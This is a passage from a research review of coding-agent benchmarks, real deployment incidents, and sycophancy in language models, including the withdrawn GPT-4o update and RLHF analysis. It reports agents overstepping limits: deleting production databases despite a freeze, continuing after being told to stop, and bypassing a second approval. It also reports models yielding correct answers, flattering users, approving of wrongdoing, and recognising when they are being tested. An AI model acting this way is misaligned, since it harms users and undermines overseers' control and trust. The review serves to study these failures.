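| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 41% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 12% |

The strongest models still scored highest, but their scores fell the most, and their lead over Sonnet 4.6 shrank from nearly 30 points to between six and eight. Sonnet's small drop may be due to chance, since each model did the tasks alone only once. The user's fussiness explains only part of the effect. With a more cooperative user who gave requirements when asked, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still scored only 29.3 per cent.

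Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failed runs. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each accounted for about a third of the labels, and misunderstandings for about 14 per cent. The forgotten requirements match RealCLI's finding about earlier constraints. Another 12 per cent of the labels concerned requirements that the user never mentioned, which is a fault in the test. Such omissions may help explain why success held up better in RealCLI, where the test software normally prevents the user from finishing before delivering every piece of the task. In SWE-INTERACT the agent decides when to submit, and Kimi usually did so after the first correction.

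Wu and colleagues' results are more favourable to capable models. They reconstructed 109 tasks from real coding sessions and counted how often a simulated user had to correct the agent. Opus 4.8, the strongest of the seven models, needed 1.38 corrections per task, and MiniMax-2.7, the weakest, needed 2.17. The correlation between success and corrections was −0.92. All seven models ran in the same harness, so differences in harness can't explain the ranking.

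Users benefit from having to correct an agent less often. But an agent that is worse at programming makes more mistakes for the user to correct, so the number of corrections partly measures task success. It also leaves out lapses the user doesn't notice, such as the agent deleting the wrong file, and wouldn't distinguish an agent that asked before acting from one that guessed correctly.

*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models and scores the software and the user's own requirements separately. For example, a shop owner may be unable to install anything, and a first-time contributor to a project may need a patch that leaves other people's changes alone. GPT-6 Astra did best, satisfying both the original task and the user in 48 per cent of 100 cases, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-5.5. The joint score doesn't show how much of this improvement came from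 better programming.

Wang and colleagues also tested a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, which completed 45 per cent of the original tasks without the user's extra requirements and 24 per cent with them. They had used Luna to look for tasks that it could solve normally but failed once the requirements were added, so the gap partly reflects how they chose the tasks. Telling Luna all the requirements at the start raised its joint score only from 19 to 20 per cent, so late information wasn't the main obstacle here, unlike in the split-instruction experiments. Some failures came from losing track of the work itself. In one shop-owner case, the agent demonstrated that its changes could be undone and then left the project without them.

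### The same lapses outside the laboratory

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents of failure in real use, taken from two public collections, into 12 failure modes. An incident counts as high autonomy if the agent led the work while people only delegated, approved or watched. The table pairs lapses from the experiments with the closest failure modes. The matches are approximate, and one incident can belong to several modes.

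| Lapse in the experiments | Closest failure mode | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an earlier constraint | Insufficient control | 81 | 36 |
| Doing more than the user asked | Boundary violation | 261 | 91 |
| Making a serious change without a pause for approval | No timely intervention | 60 | 54 |
| Carrying on when told to stop | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 |
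| Stretching an old permission | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 |

In the best-known case of an agent breaking a constraint, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database in July 2025 despite an explicit freeze on changes. In a milder case of overstepping, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. At the company PocketOS, a Cursor agent working on a routine task in a test environment deleted the production database and its backups in about nine seconds. This resembles the wrong-target errors in Ji and colleagues' experiment, except that nobody could reset the environment afterwards. When an OpenClaw agent began deleting emails from a Gmail inbox, its owner repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it deleted more than 200 before she reached her computer and ended the process.

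None of the taxonomy's 12 modes clearly matches RealCLI's weakest result, in which an agent notices, or should notice, that two instructions conflict and silently picks one. This failure may be common without producing incident reports, because the user sees only a disappointing result. The collections contain cases that caused public harm or controversy, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues warn that their counts don't show how often any failure occurs.

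They argue that the way people deploy an agent, including how much it may do before someone checks and whether anyone can undo the result, affects its failures more than the model's competence does. All 12 failure modes appear at both low and high autonomy, so they conclude that reducing autonomy changes the form of a failure rather than preventing it. The first claim fits the harness experiments, which hold the model constant. The second goes further than the evidence, since a failure can occur at both levels and still be much rarer at one of them. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many people used agents at each level.

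The incidents show how safeguards can fail. An approval step helps only if people read the requests, and Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of them. The freeze at Replit was an instruction that the agent could ignore. Amazon had a stronger safeguard, requiring two people to approve changes to production systems. But its agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the second approval and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

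## Yielding, praise and approval across model generations

People who receive undeserved agreement or praise may never find out, whereas a deleted database is hard to miss. Queen and Zou's retest of older findings suggested that newer models give up correct answers less often but tailor their praise more. Researchers use "sycophancy" to describe both of these habits, as well as approving of whatever the user has done. The three habits can change independently, so a claim that a new model is "less sycophantic" means little unless readers know which one improved.

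### Three habits with one name

A model yields when it gives up a correct answer because the user keeps objecting. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a conversation in which DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal. The simulated user insisted that the sensors weigh the cars, and on the twelfth turn the model agreed.

Praise is sycophantic when it reflects what the author wants to hear more than the quality of the work. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) quotes a Gemini model's reply to a user who claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and wanted to hear that it was a breakthrough. The model called the user a visionary and brought up Leonardo da Vinci.

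Approval concerns what the user did. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who had hung rubbish bags from a tree because a park had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable. The human answer was that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

Greater knowledge should help most with yielding, because a model that is unsure how traffic lights work has much more reason to give way than one that knows. It should only partly reduce false praise, because a model can recognise that a poem is weak and still praise it. It probably matters least for approval of bad behaviour, since a model hardly needs more facts to see what is wrong with leaving rubbish in a tree.

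### Three generations of Gemini

Keough tested eight models from Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 on 350 prompts that invite sycophancy. Each model answered every prompt under three conditions: no extra instruction, a short instruction to put truth above agreement, and a longer instruction to work through several checking steps before answering. This produced 8,830 responses between October 2025 and January 2026. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored each response from 1 (neutral, or an appropriate refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic support for a false or harmful premise).

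The prompts fall into seven categories. The table matches them loosely to the three habits and gives the average score with no extra instruction.

| Category | What the user wants | Closest habit | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egotistical validation | Praise for their intellect or abilities | Praise | 3.27 |
| Validation seeking | Support for a lifestyle choice | Approval | 2.32 |
| Flawed logic | Agreement with faulty reasoning | Yielding | 2.29 |
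| Authority pressure | Agreement with a false claim because they are an expert | Yielding | 1.98 |
| Assumption challenge | An answer that accepts a false assumption | Yielding | 1.94 |
| Moral endorsement | Approval of something unethical they did | Approval | 1.81 |
| Unethical proposals | Help with something unethical they plan to do | Approval | 1.72 |

Demands for praise were the models' clearest weakness. Across generations, the averages rose and then fell.

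| Generation | All conditions | No extra instruction | Flash model, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.43 | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.83 | 2.64 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 1.48 | 2.01 | 1.53 |

The first column understates how sycophantic the models are by default, because the model was instructed not to be sycophantic in about two-thirds of those responses. The mix of models tested also differs between generations. The test included no Pro version of Gemini 2.0, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most sycophantic model tested. Comparing only the Flash models shows the same pattern with a smaller peak.

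Keough measures the size of the rise from 2.0 to 2.5 with Cliff's delta. For one randomly chosen response from each generation, this is

δ = P(the 2.5 response scores higher) − P(the 2.0 response scores higher)

The effect size was 0.19, which is small by convention. It would be 0.19 if, for example, the newer response scored higher in 30 per cent of pairs, lower in 11 per cent, and the same in the rest. Most of the increase was in particular categories. On demands for praise, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.15 with no extra instruction, compared with 2.77 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A user asking ordinary questions might not have noticed a change between those two models, but one seeking praise would have.

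Capability alone is hard to reconcile with the rise in sycophancy from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 and the fall in 3.0. If greater capability consistently raised or lowered sycophancy, the trend would not have reversed. Within generations, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash in Gemini 2.5 (1.94 against 1.71) but slightly less so in Gemini 3.0 (1.46 against 1.53). Changes in training are a more likely cause, though three generations from one developer are not enough to identify which changes mattered. Sycophancy in Gemini 3.0 was statistically indistinguishable from that in 2.0, despite two generations of progress in other abilities.

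The short instruction lowered the average from 2.21 to 1.16, and from 3.27 to 1.28 on demands for praise. The models could therefore withhold flattery but didn't do so by default. The longer instruction worked less well, with an average of 1.42.

Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview judged models from its own family and gave itself the lowest score of the eight models. But DeepSeek V3 rescored a sample and was about half a point more lenient towards all three generations, so favouritism probably didn't cause the rise and fall. The check against human opinion is weaker. Keough, three family members and one other person rated 73 responses on which the judge's own votes had differed, and their sycophancy scores correlated with the judge's at only 0.23. The differences between generations are more trustworthy than the score of any single reply.

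### What the figure of 49 means

Keough compared models with one another, so the results can't show how much approval a person would have given. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in the version of their study that *Science* published in March 2026. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice that people had also answered. A second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from people the community had judged to be in the wrong. A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

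For the advice and the harmful actions, GPT-4o judged whether each reply approved of what the user had done. The main measure is

endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

On the Reddit posts, the models could answer only with a verdict for or against the author.

The abstract states that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats this, but the difference in the data is 49 percentage points. Humans approved in 39 per cent of their answers to the requests for advice. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that baseline, and the average difference is 48 percentage points, which puts the models at about 87 per cent. The Decoder's own caption for the chart gives the differences as 38 to 55 percentage points.

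On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the author in 51 per cent of cases, while humans never did. Stanford University (2026) explains that the figure of 49 covers both the advice and the Reddit posts, and it is roughly the average of the two gaps between models and humans, 48 and 51 percentage points. It can't be a percentage increase, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. For advice, a 49 per cent increase over the human rate would have put the models at only 58 per cent, but they approved more than twice as often as humans, so the usual wording understates the gap.

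Some features of the measure also make the gap look larger. It leaves out the majority of replies, which took no explicit side. The typical model took a side on only 885 of the requests for advice and 1,432 of the harmful statements. The average endorsement rate of 47 per cent for harmful actions therefore means that models explicitly approved of roughly a tenth of all the statements. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the omitted replies in different ways. The human rate on Reddit is zero because of how the posts were chosen, so a model that made occasional mistakes would exceed it.

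According to the preprint, Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025. The models included GPT-5, but also Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. On requests for advice, Mistral-7B, one of the weakest models in the group, came closest to the human rate, so greater capability evidently hadn't made the others more critical.

### Apologies and trust

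Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

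Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was after the approving reply than after the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
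| Imagined dilemma, "human" or "AI" author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smallest for people's own conflicts, where willingness to repair fell by about 10 per cent. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval.

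Participants nevertheless preferred the approving replies. They rated these replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and trusted the model's competence and integrity 6 to 9 per cent more. In two of the experiments, they were also 13 per cent more likely to want to use the model again. A neutral tone didn't weaken the effect of approval on their judgement. They trusted advice more when they thought a human had written it, but approval influenced them just as much when they thought an AI had.

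None of the experiments included a balanced reply, so the results show only the difference between approval and criticism. Approval may have made people less willing to apologise, criticism may have made them more willing, or both. The ratings record participants' intentions immediately after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. Still, the preference for approving replies matters for training, because a developer that rewards whatever users rate highly would reward approval.

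### The same chatbot in August and October

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in longer conversations about more damaging beliefs. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with the model Kimi K2 playing a user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of mania or psychosis, or was developing a pseudo-scientific theory. They used the same 14 opening messages on the ChatGPT website and through the API, which other programs use to reach a model. Two research assistants marked each reply for harmful behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as pushing back, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

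On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5. In a conversation about vaccines, ChatGPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering and then remarked that the result read like a real leak. ChatGPT-5 was better but still averaged nearly one point of sycophancy per turn, and it flattered the user more often than it pushed back. The score reflects strength as well as frequency, so that average could mean mild flattery in almost every reply or strong flattery in about a third of them.

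ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, while ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API than on the website. A researcher who used only the API would have overestimated the improvement users experienced from one model to the next.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with the SpiralBench project's results from mid-August, which used the same prompts and access point, "gpt-5-chat-latest". In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. The results for ChatGPT-4o had hardly changed, so a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal, and OpenAI had probably updated the model behind the name.

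This is strong evidence that a developer can change this behaviour quickly, without waiting for a more capable generation of models. Results for "ChatGPT-5" should also be reported with a date. The exact ratios are less certain, because there were only 14 conversations for each combination and the two assistants' marks for individual behaviours correlated at just 0.41.

### Up to 25 rounds of disagreement

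Many older tests of yielding challenge the model only once or a few times, but Tang and colleagues challenge it for up to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a user who is certain of a false claim, never concedes and must make a new argument in each message. It chooses from 24 tactics, including emotional appeals and the assertion that everybody knows the claim is true.

Half of the 200 opening questions contain a factual error and half rest on a stereotype. After each reply, Claude Sonnet 5, now acting as judge, rates how firmly the tested model holds the correct position. A collapse means the model asserts the false claim as a general truth in its own words.

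| Model | Factual errors: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

All four models resisted stereotypes better than factual errors. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers train models to reject stereotypes but not to defend ordinary facts against a stubborn user. The large differences between models also point to developers' methods as a cause.

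Gemini 3.1 Pro knew many more of the answers than the small open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, but this clearly didn't make it better at holding to them. When the questions that each model got wrong at the start are excluded from the figures for factual errors, Gemini gave up 91 of its 94 correct answers (97 per cent), Olmo gave up 53 of 63 (84 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Terra gave up 63 of 98 (64 per cent). The comparison with Olmo is rough because it could see only the last ten turns.

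Some models write out reasoning before they reply, which gives more direct evidence. Where this reasoning was available, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of collapses, depending on the model and the type of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Zyskind's study of research questions found a similar gap between what models judged to be true and what they told users.

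The tactics that worked also suggest that the models weren't simply weighing new evidence. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for appeals to logic, which were fallacious. The comparison isn't controlled, because the simulated user chose when to use each tactic.

Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the final collapse rates show how models behave under sustained pressure, not how often they fail in everyday use. The rates also depend on the simulated user's skill. With a fixed script of objections, DeepSeek collapsed on 20 per cent of the factual questions within five turns, compared with 50 per cent without the script. The judge seems adequate, since a human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts.

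Yielding can even outlast the argument. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user press for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then ask the model to ignore that pressure. The lasting effect is

Δ = p(wrong answer after the request) − p(wrong answer with no pressure)

On a set of difficult questions, Δ was 0.63 for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), 0.26 for one with 7 billion and 0.27 for one with 14 billion. Greater size therefore helped up to 7 billion parameters but not beyond. Having the user admit the mistake rarely restored normal behaviour, but deleting the earlier conversation always did. Shnaidman tested only small, older models, so current assistants may recover better. Starting a new conversation is still an easy precaution for a user who has been arguing for the wrong side.

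### Less sycophancy or better hidden sycophancy

Sycophancy has fallen substantially in several newer models, but a model that improves markedly in its developer's own evaluation can still fail often under pressure. ChatGPT-5 flattered less than ChatGPT-4o, and Gemini 3.0 reversed the increase in Gemini 2.5. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a marked improvement in sycophancy over Sonnet 4.6, but in Tang and colleagues' test, Sonnet 5 gave up 73 per cent of the facts it had first stated correctly.

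The sycophancy that remains is often hard to detect. Keough also sorted the responses into those that complied with the user's request and those that refused or redirected it. About a fifth of all responses counted as refusals but still scored at least 3 out of 5 for sycophancy. One user wanted support for claiming 90 per cent of a house as a home office for tax purposes. The model said it could "absolutely validate the spirit" of the protest before declining to endorse the claim. A test that measured only refusal would miss the sycophancy in this reply.

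In Tang and colleagues' test, some replies that avoided a collapse were no better than those that collapsed. When the simulated user maintained that Vietnamese people are generally thieves, one model told the user not to believe this of everyone but to act as if it were true. Because the model had never asserted the stereotype, Tang and colleagues didn't count the reply as a collapse, but they recorded such advice separately.

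Users are poorly placed to notice the problem. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the approving model as objective or unbiased about as often as the critical one (7 and 8 per cent of their comments). A further weakness of developers' tests is that a model may recognise them. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much more likely than earlier models to remark that it is being tested, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour, but if these effects grew, a good score would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary conversations.

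These findings establish that simple tests miss a good deal of sycophancy, but not that models have become better at hiding it. Keough, who scored three Gemini generations on the same scale, even infers that hedged refusals are becoming less common, because sycophancy and untruthfulness were more closely correlated in each newer generation. The evidence suggests a real but uneven reduction in praise and yielding since early 2025. The evidence for approval is weaker because no comparable study has compared current models with humans, as Cheng and colleagues did with earlier ones.

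### When the user is right

A developer could improve most of these scores by training a model to disagree with everyone. Tang and colleagues' simulated user was always wrong, and so were the Reddit posters in Cheng and colleagues' sample. Keough's short instruction made Gemini challenge or refuse 99.9 per cent of the prompts, but every prompt was designed to warrant pushback. None of these tests would detect overcorrection, in which a model resists a user who is right.

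Suppose users object to 100 answers, 60 of them correct and 40 wrong. The table compares how often three models give way.

| Model | Gives way when the user is wrong | Gives way when the user is right | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 90% | 90% | 42 |
| Stubborn | 10% | 10% | 58 |
| Discerning | 10% | 80% | 86 |

The stubborn and discerning models would score the same on a test in which the user is always wrong. But the stubborn model rejects nine out of ten valid corrections, and its users end up with 58 correct answers, slightly fewer than the 60 they would have if it had never changed an answer.

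Some evidence suggests overcorrection in tone. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies than Sonnet 4.6, meaning replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This is different from rejecting a valid correction. A stronger overcorrection could do harm. In the live experiment, the critical version of GPT-4o treated every participant's actions as unjustified, although nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the people it made more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

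Greater capability should help more with overcorrection than with flattery. If a programmer says that a library removed a function last month, a model trained before the change has good reason to disagree but is wrong. A model that searches the release notes before answering can find out whether the programmer is right.

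## The withdrawn GPT-4o update and what preference training rewards

The large differences between developers' models suggest that training affects sycophancy more than general ability does. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The update and the version it replaced differed mainly in their post-training, so they make a closer comparison than models from different developers or generations.

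### Less than a week in April 2025

OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and had since released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two accounts, OpenAI explains that the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's replies.

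The new version did well in most checks before release. Results "generally looked good" on OpenAI's automated tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and released the model.

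OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't see, to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

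In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second account three days later, it added that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but called this an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs-up reward is a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

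The episode shows that behaviour can change sharply between versions of the same model, and that restoring the old version can undo the change. There is less evidence that capability did not decline. OpenAI gave no figures for its tests, and Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) notes that OpenAI published no new benchmarks, saying the improvements were hard to quantify. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and its *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 change to the Model Spec that clarifies how assistants should handle false premises.

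### How a reward changes the odds

When developers train a model on rewards, they usually also penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour, since it could otherwise drift into odd text that happens to score highly. The standard objective is

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different replies have changed. For each prompt, the solution is

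new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The formula uses ∝, meaning "proportional to", because the new probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 1. A smaller β weakens the penalty for departing from the original model, so training can change the model more.

Suppose 40 per cent of a model's replies to poets are flattering, and these receive 0.5 more reward than the frank ones. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.72. The odds go from 40:60 to about 109:60, so flattering replies rise to about 64 per cent. If β is 0.25, they rise to 83 per cent. But if only 1 per cent of the original replies were flattering, training with β at 0.5 would raise them to only 2.7 per cent. The result depends on how often the model flattered before this stage as well as on the reward.

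The same arithmetic shows how an extra signal could have made GPT-4o more flattering. Suppose the main reward gives flattering replies 0.4 less than other replies, and user ratings give them 0.6 more. With the main reward alone and β at 0.5, the share of flattering replies falls from 40 to 23 per cent. If the developer averages the two signals, flattering replies score 0.1 higher than others and their share rises from 40 to 45 per cent, even though the main reward is unchanged.

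### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this process makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. For a given prompt, they divide the original model's possible replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Agreement becomes more common exactly when

average of exp(reward / β) over agreeing replies > average of exp(reward / β) over correcting replies

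(The paper's β is the inverse of this one.) When training is weak (large β), the condition reduces to whether agreeing replies earn more reward on average. When training is stronger, a few very highly rated replies can determine the outcome.

For example, suppose every correction gets a reward of 1.0, while nine in ten agreeing replies get 0.8 and the tenth, which is more charming, gets 2.0. Agreeing replies then average 0.92, less than corrections. If 40 per cent of replies agreed before training, gentle training with β at 2 lowers that slightly, to 39.5 per cent. Stronger training with β at 0.5 raises it to 47 per cent, because the model learns to write more of the charming replies. A developer who checked only the average rewards would have expected sycophancy to fall.

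Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Correcting replies scored higher for the rest, so these reward models did not generally favour agreement.

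They then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the predicted direction, though selecting from finished replies is simpler than training a model.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward for agreeing with a false claim:

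λ = β × ln(M₁ / M₀)

M₁ is the average on the left of the condition and M₀ is the average on the right. The penalty is zero if M₁ is no larger than M₀. In the example of the poets, the penalty is 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage of flattery. Of all the ways to stop agreement from rising, this penalty changes the trained model least. However, it only returns agreement to its original level, so a model that was already sycophantic would stay that way.

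The developer also needs a reliable way to detect when a user's claim is false and the reply endorses it. Endorsement can be subtle, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the corrected reward in training, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy.

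### What human raters prefer

The idea that human ratings cause sycophancy owes much to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public preference data, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, though raters also favoured truthful replies. Even the strongest features changed a reply's chance of being chosen by only about 6 percentage points.

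Sharma and colleagues next tested the preference model that had learned to predict such choices and was used to train Claude 2. It scored a polished reply endorsing a misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Optimising replies against this model made some forms of sycophancy more common and others less common. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training contributed to it.

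Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined the question with a scoring method that separates deserved from undeserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters in five countries.

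Much of the preference was for agreeing with valid claims, as an assistant should. But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. What a model learns about agreement therefore depends on which people the developer asks for their preferences and how it asks them.

A small bias among raters can have a large effect. The difference in reward between two replies is commonly modelled as the log-odds that one is preferred to the other. Leaving ties aside, the figures for Anthropic's data correspond to a reward advantage of about 0.35 for the more agreeable reply. That would raise the share of agreeable replies from 40 to 58 per cent with β at 0.5, and to 96 per cent with β at 0.1. This rough calculation ignores every other quality the reward favours, but it shows why a modest gap in the data isn't enough to predict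 how sycophantic the trained model will be.

The thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o came from users, who tend to rate approving replies more highly. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training makes a model more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because someone with a misconception may reward an answer that repeats it.

The problem could come from language-model raters as well as human ones. Many developers now have a language model score replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with criteria that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Undeserved agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with criteria that downplayed those values. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

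### Sycophancy at each stage of training

If preference training were the main cause, sycophancy should appear or rise sharply at that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three small models whose developers have published versions from each stage. They tested each model after pretraining (the base model), after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on sample conversations, and after preference training. Two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, also go through a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

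One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under increasingly elaborate rebuttals, another measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and a third measures how much it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The scores are percentages, and a higher score means the model is more sycophantic.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
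|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protecting self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
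| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Protection of the user's self-image rose mainly during SFT. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, which rose 11.7 points in the final round, when a program rather than a person judged the answers.

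Yang and colleagues emphasise that the SFT versions already scored at least 92 per cent as high as the models did after preference training. That comparison understates later changes in the test of opinions, because a model that ignored the user would still score about 50. Counting only points above 50, Tülu 3's SFT version showed 83 per cent of the sycophancy measured after preference training, and OLMo 3's showed 68 per cent of the final model's.

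Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data, using a pattern of internal activity that accompanies it. SFT and preference examples triggered the pattern to a similar degree, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. They acknowledge that a sizeable share of the SFT examples were written by other language models that had been through preference training themselves. Imitating those examples could pass on sycophancy that preference training created in the other models.

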